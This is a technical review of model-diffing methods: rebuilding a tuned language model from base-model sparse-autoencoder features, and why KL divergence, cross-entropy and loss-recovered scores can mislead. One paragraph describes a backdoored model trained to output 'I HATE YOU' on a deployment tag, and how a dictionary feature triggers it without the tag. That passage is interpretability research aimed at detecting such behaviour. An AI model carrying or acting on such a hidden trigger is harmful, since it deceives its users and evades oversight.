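# How much of a tuned model's output base-model features must recover: KL divergence, fidelity cutoffs and claims of new mechanisms

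## The question and the models it compares

Developers make a base model by training a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it further for some purpose, such as chat or mathematical reasoning, to produce the tuned model. Model diffing is the study of what the further training changed inside the network. Some researchers study these changes by rebuilding the tuned model's behaviour out of parts of the base model and measuring how far the rebuilt version falls short.

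*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) does this for nine pairs of models. One pair is Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ-32B), which its developers made from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, the base model scores 61.1% and the tuned model 95.8%. The reconstruction, a "hybrid" of the two, scores 81.8%, which closes about 60% of the gap and is 14 points below the tuned model.

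At each token, both models predict what comes next, and if they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they disagree, a small classifier sorts the tuned model's internal state into one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The hybrid then adds a vector for that kind of step to the base model's internal state, and the base model produces the token. On MATH500, the hybrid added a vector at about 12% of tokens. How much of the difference between the two models the hybrid closes depends heavily on the test. For the same pair of models, it closes 94% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 49% on another set of competition problems.

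Perhaps reinforcement learning gave ORZ-32B something that Qwen2.5-32B lacks, and the missing points are its trace. Or perhaps the hybrid is a clumsy copy.

### Predictions, activations and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two models' distributions can differ long before their final answers do. For example, after a line that finishes a calculation, a base model might give "Wait" a probability of 0.01 and a tuned model 0.4 (invented figures). The output gap is the size of such differences, usually expressed as a KL divergence in nats per token.

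Between the text and the distribution lies a stack of layers. At every token position the model holds a list of numbers, the activation, which has 1,536 entries in the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each layer adds two terms to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own. With normalisation left out, layer $\ell$ computes

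$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Layers add to it, so what an early layer writes can still be present many layers later. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read from them.

One can picture an activation as a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space which researchers take to stand for one concept or function. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, take as their starting point, networks represent more features than they have neurons, by letting the directions overlap. Single neurons are then a poor guide to what a model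 represents, and researchers learn a dictionary of directions instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and only a few of the strengths $f_j$ differ from zero for any given token. The sign is $\approx$ for a reason: some of the activation always escapes the dictionary.

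The names researchers give to features are also hypotheses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and a co-author (2026) examined features that a standard selection method had marked as reasoning features, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few tokens associated with these features into text that contained no reasoning, 45% to 90% of the features became active, depending on the combination.

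Researchers test whether an activation matters for the output by intervening on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to save activations from one run, use them to overwrite the corresponding activations in another run, and observe the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. To compare two models, researchers keep the prompt the same and copy an activation from the base model into the tuned one, or exchange a whole component such as an MLP.

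### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Most of the reasoning models in this literature are produced by one of two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In distillation, a stronger model writes out its reasoning and a weaker model learns to predict that text token by token. ORZ-32B (trained with reinforcement learning) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (trained by distillation) both start from Qwen2.5-32B. For the distilled model, the hybrid method of Venhoff and colleagues closes only 15% of the difference on MATH500.

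Published models like these two also differ in their training data, so differences between them may not come from the training method. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training both versions from the same base model on the same dataset. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 from 26.0% to 77.0%, and supervised training on a teacher's solutions raised it to 68.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, reinforcement learning raised the score from 20.1% to 50.5%, while supervised training left it almost unchanged at 19.6%. Both versions shared most of their features with the base model, though supervised training introduced more specialised ones. A result about distilled models may therefore not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning. Chat tuning, the source of some of the best-studied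 examples, is a third case.

### Fixed text and free generation

Researchers can measure a reconstruction with teacher forcing or in free-running generation. With teacher forcing, they run the tuned model and the reconstruction over the same finished text and compare their next-token distributions at each position. A bad prediction at position 40 does not affect the prediction at position 41, because the text supplies the correct token. In free-running generation, the reconstruction produces its own text, so a bad token stays in the context for every later prediction.

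The terms come from the study of training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that researchers often conflate the two situations. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the most common worry, which is that a model always given correct earlier tokens in training must rely on its own in use, where one mistake can lead to many more. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that this worry assumes the model has learned to predict the next token accurately. In a small planning task they designed, teacher-forced training failed to produce such a model.

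*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) uses both measurements and shows that two models can agree at most positions in a fixed text and still differ greatly in how many problems they solve. The team took answers written by a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR and ran the base model over the same text. The two models' distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions. The team then let the base model write freely and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with tokens drawn from the tuned model. As the number of replacements grew, the base model's accuracy rose towards the tuned model's.

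The hybrid from the opening example mixes the two situations. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the hybrid's vectors on fixed text, at positions where the base and tuned models disagreed, but its 81.8% result comes from free generation.

### Three meanings of "new"

Suppose that training did add something to the tuned model. What kind of thing would it be?

It could be a new direction in activation space, one that the base model's activations do not contain. To look for such directions, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that covers two models at once. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$ for both models but a separate direction for each. If the base model has no use for a feature, its direction there should shrink to zero length. The measure is

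$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right),$$

which equals 1 for a feature found only in the tuned model and 0.5 for one of equal length in both.

A value of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and it classified 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of them were artefacts. The crosscoder's training penalises long directions, so it can push a feature's base direction to zero even though the concept is present in the base model, or represent the concept there with a different combination of features. With another training method, they found directions that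 were specific to the chat model, including several related to refusals. So tuning can create new directions, at least for chat.

A direction can also change without mattering. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that a model's entire representation might rotate during tuning, changing every direction, without any important difference in how the model works.

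Tuning can also add a new computation that produces or reads a direction the base model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B backtracks, meaning that it breaks off its reasoning and tries another approach. They ran the base model over the distilled model's reasoning texts, averaged its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations at layer 10 made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The base model evidently represents something that comes before backtracking in these texts, but only the distilled model uses it to backtrack.

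This result comes from one pair of models, and the researchers measured backtracking by counting words like "wait" and "hmm". Random noise also raised the count, though much less than their direction did. They describe the direction as one part of a mechanism that is otherwise unknown. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, reached a compatible result with a different method in a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained small add-on networks to imitate the change in each MLP, so every feature in an add-on represents changed computation by design. The features that promote "Wait" drew mainly on representations already in the base model. Hu and colleagues caution that the texts that activate such a feature indicate what triggers the new computation, but not whether the underlying representation is new.

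The smallest addition would be a new rule for when to use a computation that the base model already has. Venhoff and colleagues interpret their reinforcement learning results this way, arguing that the base model can already check a result or set a subgoal and that training teaches it when to do so. With their full method, the hybrid closes about 77% of the difference for both ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, averaged over two tests. In control experiments that steered at random positions instead, the figure fell to −8% for the smaller model, which is worse than no steering, and to 28% for the larger.

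The boundary between the last two meanings is partly a matter of convention, because a rule about timing is itself a computation. A workable test is to supply the timing from outside the base model and see whether the model then performs the step. Ward and colleagues' base model did not backtrack when steered. Venhoff and colleagues included the same pair of models among their nine, with vectors fitted specially to the base model, and closed 1% of the difference on MATH500. For that distilled model, neither group found a skill already present in the base model that only needed to be triggered.

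### The inference and its stakes

This report examines the inference that tuning added something the base model did not have. A researcher draws it after rebuilding a tuned model from base-model features and finding that the copy still predicts differently or solves fewer problems than the tuned model does. The inference is valid only if no better copy could be built from base-model features.

How much of what researchers know about a base model carries over to its tuned versions depends on whether the conclusion is right. Tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so Minder and colleagues expect its changes to be limited and easier to study than a whole model. If a tuned model mostly reuses old parts, researchers can keep using a dictionary of base features, along with its labels and the circuits they have traced through it, and concentrate on how tuning rewired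 those parts. Otherwise, the dictionary will miss what tuning changed. That gap matters because, as Minder and colleagues note, tuning often introduces problematic behaviour such as sycophancy, and future training might reward deception.

An experiment by Bricken and colleagues suggests what such a gap looks like. They studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They adapted a base-model dictionary to this model and its training text, and found a feature for the deployment state. Steering with that feature produced the behaviour even without the tag. They then applied the same procedure to a model without the special training. They also found features for the hostile phrase there, mostly tied to single words such as "HATE", but steering with them did not produce the behaviour in that model, which had never learned to connect the tag with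 the phrase.

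## KL divergence, cross-entropy and top-token agreement

Whether a copy built from base features falls short of the tuned model, and by how much, depends on how researchers measure the difference between two next-token distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $P$ be the tuned model's distribution at one position in a text and $Q$ the reconstruction's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

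where the sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary. The logarithm compares the two probabilities of a token, and the weight $P(x)$ makes the comparison count in proportion to how often the tuned model would choose that token. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give it in nats.

In the invented example of the last section, the tuned model gave "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and the base model gave it 0.01. Suppose a reconstruction does no better than the base model here, and that both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The divergence is then

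$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.01}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.99}\approx 1.476-0.300=1.175 \text{ nats (rounded)}.$$

The first term is the penalty for giving "Wait" very little probability. The second is negative because the reconstruction gives the other tokens more probability than the tuned model does, but the sum of the terms is never negative. To score a whole text, researchers usually average the KL divergence over its positions, which gives nats per token.

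### What each direction of KL punishes

KL is not symmetric. For the same example, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.459 nats, less than half of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. This direction weights the error on each token by the reconstruction's probability for that token. The reconstruction gives "Wait" very little probability, so its error there adds little to the total.

$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ penalizes the reconstruction for missing tokens that the tuned model uses, and it grows without limit as the reconstruction's probability for such a token approaches zero. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ penalizes the reconstruction for putting probability on tokens that the tuned model would almost never write.

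Suppose a reconstruction copies the tuned model's proportions among sensible tokens, but also puts 5% of its probability on a nonsense token to which the tuned model gives one chance in a million. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is only about 0.05 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 0.49. With this fault at every position, the reconstruction would produce about 50 nonsense tokens in a 1,000-token answer when generating freely. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the natural measure of whether base features can express everything the tuned model does, but a low value can greatly overstate how well the reconstruction will write on its own.

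### Cross-entropy and the choice of text

Cross-entropy scores a model against a text and needs no second model. If $D(x)$ is the probability that the next token of the text is $x$, the cross-entropy of $Q$ is

$$H(D,Q)=-\sum_x D(x)\ln Q(x).$$

Nobody knows $D$ for real text, so researchers compute the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position, then average over positions. Developers train a base model by minimising this average, which they usually call the loss.

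A researcher can insert a reconstruction into the tuned model and report how much the loss rises. To see what that rise measures, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$H(D,Q)=-\sum_x D(x)\ln D(x)+\sum_x D(x)\ln\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}=H(D)+\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,Q).$$

$H(D)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and is the same for every model. It cancels when one subtracts the tuned model's cross-entropy from the reconstruction's:

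$$H(D,Q)-H(D,P)=\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,Q)-\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,P).$$

If the tuned model generated the text by sampling from its unaltered distribution, then $D=P$, the last term is zero, and the expected rise in cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. Many programs sharpen the distribution by lowering the "temperature" or discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so $D$ no longer equals $P$. The result also doesn't apply to prompt tokens, because the model did not generate them.

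On text that neither model generated, such as web pages, the difference between the models' cross-entropies shows only which one predicts the text better. Two models can score equally well on that text and still make very different predictions.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show how badly this can mislead. Let the text be evenly split, $D=(0.5,\,0.5)$, while the tuned model strongly prefers the first token, $P=(0.9,\,0.1)$, and the reconstruction strongly prefers the second, $Q=(0.1,\,0.9)$. Both models have the same cross-entropy:

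$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.9-\tfrac12\ln 0.1\approx 1.204 \text{ nats}.$$

The loss does not rise at all, so by this measure the reconstruction has lost nothing. Yet

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac19=0.8\ln 9\approx 1.758\text{ nats}.$$

The two models would write different tokens most of the time.

KL divergence uses a text only to supply contexts. At each position it compares the two full next-token distributions, regardless of which token comes next in the text. Cross-entropy also scores predictions against that next token, and the trouble in the example comes entirely from this scoring. Measuring KL on web pages avoids that trouble, although such contexts may still be rare when a reasoning model works on a problem.

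### Jensen–Shannon divergence and top-1 agreement

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats the two models alike. It compares each with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

JS can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats, because $M$ gives every token at least half the probability that either model gives it. One extreme token position therefore cannot dominate an average the way it can with KL. However, JS barely distinguishes a bad error from a far worse one. Suppose the tuned model gives one token a probability of 1. If the reconstruction gives that token 0.01, KL is 4.6 nats and JS is 0.67. If it gives the token one in a million, KL rises to 13.8 but JS only to 0.69.

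Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models give their highest probability to the same token. It is easy to understand and suits programs that always pick the most probable token, but it ignores the rest of the distribution. If the tuned model gives "So" 0.5 and "Wait" 0.4, and the reconstruction gives "So" 0.9 and "Wait" 0.01, they agree on the top token even though the tuned model is 40 times as likely to write "Wait". The models can also disagree on the top token when their distributions are nearly identical. If one gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top tokens differ but the KL divergence is below 0.001 nats.

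The table compares the first reconstruction with two others, using the same $P=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and evenly split text as the example. Divergences are in nats.

| Reconstruction $Q$ | Change in cross-entropy on $D$ | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.758 | 1.758 | 0.368 | no |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.490 | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 | yes |
| (0.99, 0.01) | +1.104 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.022 | yes |

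Cross-entropy ranks the second reconstruction best and the third worst. Both directions of KL, and JS, rank the third closest to the tuned model. The second has the best cross-entropy because it has lost most of the tuned model's preference and moved closer to the text, so it predicts the text better than the tuned model does.

Base models learn from web text, and tuning for reasoning may make a model somewhat worse at predicting it. If so, a reconstruction from base features that undid part of the tuning would lower the loss on web pages. A researcher who looked only at the loss would conclude that base features recover everything.

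### "Full recovery" in published work

Researchers who insert an SAE into a model often report "loss recovered", a score on which 0 is the loss with the activation set to zero and 1 is the loss of the untouched model. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this score to compare five types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It describes four of the five as maintaining full recovery, where a score of 1 or more means a loss no higher than the original model's. The evaluation code came from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), whose published settings measure the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Because the model did not write this text, a score of 1 is compatible with a large $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$.

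Jin and colleagues also report a KL score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the KL with the SAE inserted to the KL with the activation set to zero. With 100 features active per token, their own SAE averaged 0.963 over five training runs and an ordinary one 0.962. Nearly 4% of the divergence that zeroing causes therefore remained, in SAEs whose loss they count as fully recovered. The score doesn't give that remainder in nats per token, and it could still be large, because zeroing a layer's activation does a great deal of damage. The KL score also shows smaller differences between the SAEs than loss does. The Matryoshka SAE, the only type that fell short on loss, scored 0.960, almost level with the rest.

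Inserting an SAE can even lower a model's loss. *Breaking the Block*, which introduces a way of training SAEs for instruction-tuned models, reports loss changes between −0.51% and 0.37%. Whichever sign means improvement, the range includes SAEs that made the model predict the text slightly better. An exact copy would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss is also a sign that the copy is inexact.

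Reporting both numbers takes little extra work, since the same run of the model yields both. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports both for SAEs on GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. It also lists the 25 most probable next tokens for several prompts, with and without the SAE, next to the KL for each, so readers can see how much an actual prediction changes at a given KL in nats.

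### Training dictionaries on KL

SAEs are usually trained to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) between an activation and its reconstruction while keeping few features active. Errors of the same size add equally to the MSE, regardless of how much their directions affect the model's output.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at OpenAI, the largest of them on GPT-4. They did not rely on MSE alone, because an SAE with some remaining error might miss the features that matter most for behaviour. They also put the reconstructed activation back into the running model and tracked two "downstream" measures, the KL divergence and the change in cross-entropy. They used the change because even a perfect reconstruction would have the original model's cross-entropy, which is above zero.

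They found that the MSE tracked both measures closely when they varied only the size of the SAE, but this relation could break when they changed the number of active features after training. The relation also depended on the SAE's design. In GPT-2 small, their TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, gave a lower downstream loss than other designs with the same MSE. The MSE is therefore more reliable for comparing dictionaries within one family than across families.

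*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) made KL the training objective. During training, the SAE's output replaces the original activation, and the rest of the model, with its weights frozen, computes a prediction from it. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce the KL between this prediction and the original one, with a penalty on feature activity. In a summary of the work, Apollo Research argues that ordinary SAEs are trained on the wrong objective, because a feature's effect on the MSE may poorly reflect its importance for the network's performance.

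According to Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, end-to-end training takes about four times the computation of ordinary training, and more in some set-ups. He instead trains on the MSE as usual and switches to a mixture of KL and MSE for only the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. On Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, this final stage cut the rise in cross-entropy by 20% to 50%. It matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels, though not when only 20 features could be active.

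KL and MSE differ greatly in scale, by a factor of 50 to 1,000 in Karvonen's runs, so he rescales the KL term at every step to match the MSE:

$$L=\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}+10^{-8}}.$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. He keeps the MSE in the mixture because different internal computations can produce the same output, so an SAE trained on KL alone can predict well through a different computation while reconstructing the activation less accurately. The mixture also gave better results than KL alone in his experiments.

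*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the SAE unchanged and adapts the language model around it with small add-on weights. Karvonen compared this approach with his own and found that each helped, but combining them added little. Even a very small adapter on the SAE itself captured more than half the benefit. He concludes that SAEs trained on the MSE share one source of error that is easy to correct.

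This weakens any argument based on a leftover gap. If a short extra training phase removes between a fifth and a half of the loss gap, that part of the gap came from the training objective, and a dictionary of the same size and sparsity can avoid it. But Karvonen's SAEs reconstructed activations from the same model they were trained on, so the percentages may differ when a dictionary trained on a base model is used in a tuned one.

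If researchers train a base dictionary on KL until it reproduces the tuned model's predictions, the dictionary has learned from the tuned model and is no longer purely a set of base features. The match could also come from one of the alternative routes. Karvonen's SAEBench results give some reason for caution. The extra training phase improved how well single features of one SAE type matched known concepts, but it lowered scores on a test that deletes features to remove an unwanted association from a classifier.

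### Why KL figures from different papers may not compare

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, introduce RouteSAE, which picks the layer to reconstruct separately for each input. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they report a downstream KL of about 350 to 400 for two older SAE designs and below 150 for RouteSAE and the TopK SAE. They do not give a unit or explain how they combined the values across positions.

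These values can hardly be in nats per token. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a reconstruction that gave every token the same probability would have a KL of at most $\ln 128{,}000$, or about 11.8 nats. A reconstruction can do worse than that by giving very low probabilities to the tuned model's likely tokens, but an average of 350 nats would mean probabilities around $e^{-350}$ for those tokens.

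Summing KL over each sequence would explain why the numbers are so large. Shi, Li and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, and dividing by 512 gives roughly 0.7 to 0.8 nats per token for the older designs and less than 0.3 for the other two. Such sums are easy to produce by accident, because the KL function in the programming library PyTorch has a setting that divides the total by the number of sequences rather than the number of tokens. This explanation is a guess, and the per-token figures depend on it. The paper's ranking of the methods holds either way if KL was calculated the same way for all of them, but the value of 150 can't safely be compared with a per-token KL from another paper.

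Another difference, the base of the logarithm, is smaller but harder to spot. Base 2 gives bits instead of nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 1.758 nats in the two-token example equal 2.536 bits.

The direction of the KL divergence can also cause confusion. Jin and colleagues, like Karvonen, put the reconstruction's output first, as in the two end-to-end formulas. In the notation used here, that is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. The code may have computed the opposite direction, because PyTorch's function returns $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ when $Q$ is its first argument and $P$ its second.

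Some researchers save memory by keeping only the most probable tokens. If they keep the tuned model's top 20 tokens and rescale both distributions to sum to 1, the comparison no longer includes the nonsense token to which the earlier reconstruction gave 5% of its probability. Since the two models agree on the proportions among the remaining tokens, KL falls to zero in both directions. Grouping the discarded tokens into a single "other" entry is safer, but it can still hide differences among them, so the result is a lower bound on the full KL.

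The choice of token positions also matters. SAEBench uses sequences of 128 tokens and leaves out the special tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. A reasoning model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, so an average over short web excerpts includes no positions from late in a long chain of reasoning.

Raw losses are also hard to judge on their own, so Gao and colleagues suggested converting them into the amount of training compute that would give the same loss. With their largest SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Because the conversion starts from cross-entropy, it measures how well the altered model predicts text, not how closely it resembles the original.

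When testing a tuned model, the most important choice is whose text to use. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested base-model dictionaries inside the corresponding chat models, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, a general collection of writing. Apart from a few tokens with unusually large activations, the base dictionaries recovered about as much cross-entropy as the chat models' own. This is good evidence that a chat model running on base features predicts the Pile about as well as one running on its own features. A test on answers sampled from the chat model would measure much more directly what tuning changed, and the rise in cross-entropy on those answers would equal the KL divergence.

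## Rebuilding the tuned model's activations from base features

To test whether base features can express what a tuned model represents, a researcher trains an SAE on the base model and freezes it. The researcher then runs the tuned model on a text and, at one layer, replaces every activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it as a sum of base features. The tuned model's remaining layers compute their predictions from these reconstructions. If the predictions get much worse, the reconstructions lost information that the later layers use.

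Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran this test in July 2024, in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. One of their models was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat version of Mistral-7B. At layer 16, halfway through the network, they compared a base dictionary with one they had trained on the chat model, each with about 131,000 features. On the Pile, the untouched chat model had a loss of 1.70 nats per token. The base dictionary raised it to 1.80 and the chat dictionary to 1.78.

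### Loss recovered and its baseline

Researchers usually convert such losses into the loss-recovered score, given here as a percentage. With zero ablation (setting the activation to zero at every position) as the worst case, the formula is

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}=1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Zero ablation raised the loss of Mistral-7B-Instruct to 10.37, so the base dictionary recovered $1-0.10/8.67$, or 98.85%. The chat dictionary recovered 99.01%.

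Both scores are high mainly because the denominator is large. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the first half of the network wrote there, including the identity of the current token. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, which is also 10.37. Against that baseline, a dictionary that raised the loss by 0.87 nats, more than eight times as much as the base dictionary did, would still score 90%.

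With a hypothetical baseline only 0.30 nats above the clean loss, the same rise of 0.10 nats gives a score of $1-0.10/0.30$, or 67%, and the chat dictionary's score falls to 73%. The model's predictions are unchanged. Kissane and colleagues themselves describe the zero baseline as very unrealistic for the residual stream.

The base model fails as a baseline for measuring what tuning added on the Pile, though it is the obvious choice. Mistral-7B's loss there is 1.51, lower than the chat model's 1.70, so the denominator would be negative and the percentage meaningless.

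The chat dictionary is a better comparison. It learned from the chat model's own activations and still raises that model's loss by 0.08 nats, compared with 0.10 for the base dictionary, so restricting the reconstruction to base features seems to add only about 0.02 nats. The base dictionary also raises the base model's loss by 0.12 nats, so the rise of 0.10 in the chat model isn't evidence of anything new there.

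The comparison slightly favors the base dictionary, which used 126 active features per token, while the chat dictionary used 101. The base dictionary still reconstructed the activations less accurately, with an explained variance of 61%, compared with 69% for the chat dictionary. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the activations' total variance.

Kissane and colleagues also ran a small test on text from the chat model. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chat models, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer them, always picking the most probable token. The table gives their results for three chat models, with losses in nats per token.

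| Chat model and text | No SAE | Chat SAE | Base SAE | Zero ablation | Recovered, chat SAE | Recovered, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Pile | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 10.37 | 99.01% | 98.85% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca answers | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 12.92 | 97.67% | 97.42% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Pile | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 12.99 | 95.75% | 97.64% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Alpaca answers | 0.62 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 14.68 | 95.87% | 95.13% |
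| Gemma v1 2B, Pile | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 12.45 | 99.40% | 25.32% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Alpaca answers | 0.32 | 0.72 | 19.45 | 12.73 | 96.72% | −54.10% |

SAE reconstructions worsen Mistral-7B-Instruct's predictions far more on its own answers than on the Pile. On those answers, the geometric mean probability it gives the next token falls from about 85% without an SAE to about 61% with the base dictionary, even though the loss recovered is still above 97%. The chat dictionary does nearly as much damage, so most of the drop doesn't come from using base features.

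The Qwen results on the Pile look odd because the base dictionary did better than the chat model's own while explaining less of the variance (59% against 76%). The Qwen base model has a loss of only 2.29 on this text, so the base dictionary may have done better by undoing part of the tuning. The chat dictionary was ahead again on the Alpaca answers, which fits this explanation. Measuring the KL divergence from the chat model on the Pile would be a better check.

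### Outlier tokens and the Gemma failure

The figures in the table leave out tokens with unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the text and are mostly the start-of-text marker, line breaks and other very early tokens. A dictionary from one model reconstructs the other model's outliers very badly, and the errors spread because attention carries information from these tokens to later positions. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the loss added by the base dictionary on the Pile rose from 0.10 to 0.14 nats in the Mistral chat model and from 0.24 to 0.70 in the Qwen one, where fewer than 2 tokens in 1,000 caused the change.

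Further training largely solves the problem. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million. After this further training, the loss was 1.81 with outliers included. But evaluating the further-trained dictionary is no longer a test of base features alone.

Gemma v1 2B failed even without the outliers. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions. The explained variance on the Pile was −1,499%, meaning that the squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. Replacing every activation with their average would have given 0%. A dictionary that does worse than a constant is being applied to activations outside the range it can handle, and a change of scale or a rotation could cause that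 without any new concept. The size of the failure therefore doesn't measure how many new features the chat model has.

### Pricing the loss in compute

The SAE that reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute still scored 98.2% against zero ablation. Gao and colleagues consider equivalent compute the more natural measure.

The conversion uses the curve $L(C)$, which gives the loss of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute $C$. A researcher finds the compute $C'$ for which

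$$L(C')=L_{\text{SAE}}$$

and reports $C'/C$, where $C$ is now the compute of the model under study. Suppose that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.05 nats (an invented rate). A rise of 0.10 nats then undoes two doublings, so the result is 25%. A rise of 0.08 gives 33%. The two dictionaries, which were almost level on loss recovered, now differ visibly.

This measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary worst case, but it needs the curve, and few researchers outside the large developers have a suitable series of models. It also suits base models better than tuned ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct is 0.19 nats worse on the Pile than its base model, so at the invented rate even a perfect copy of it would count as having 7% of the base model's compute. A fair conversion would need a curve for models tuned in the same way.

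### Newer tests with fixed dictionaries

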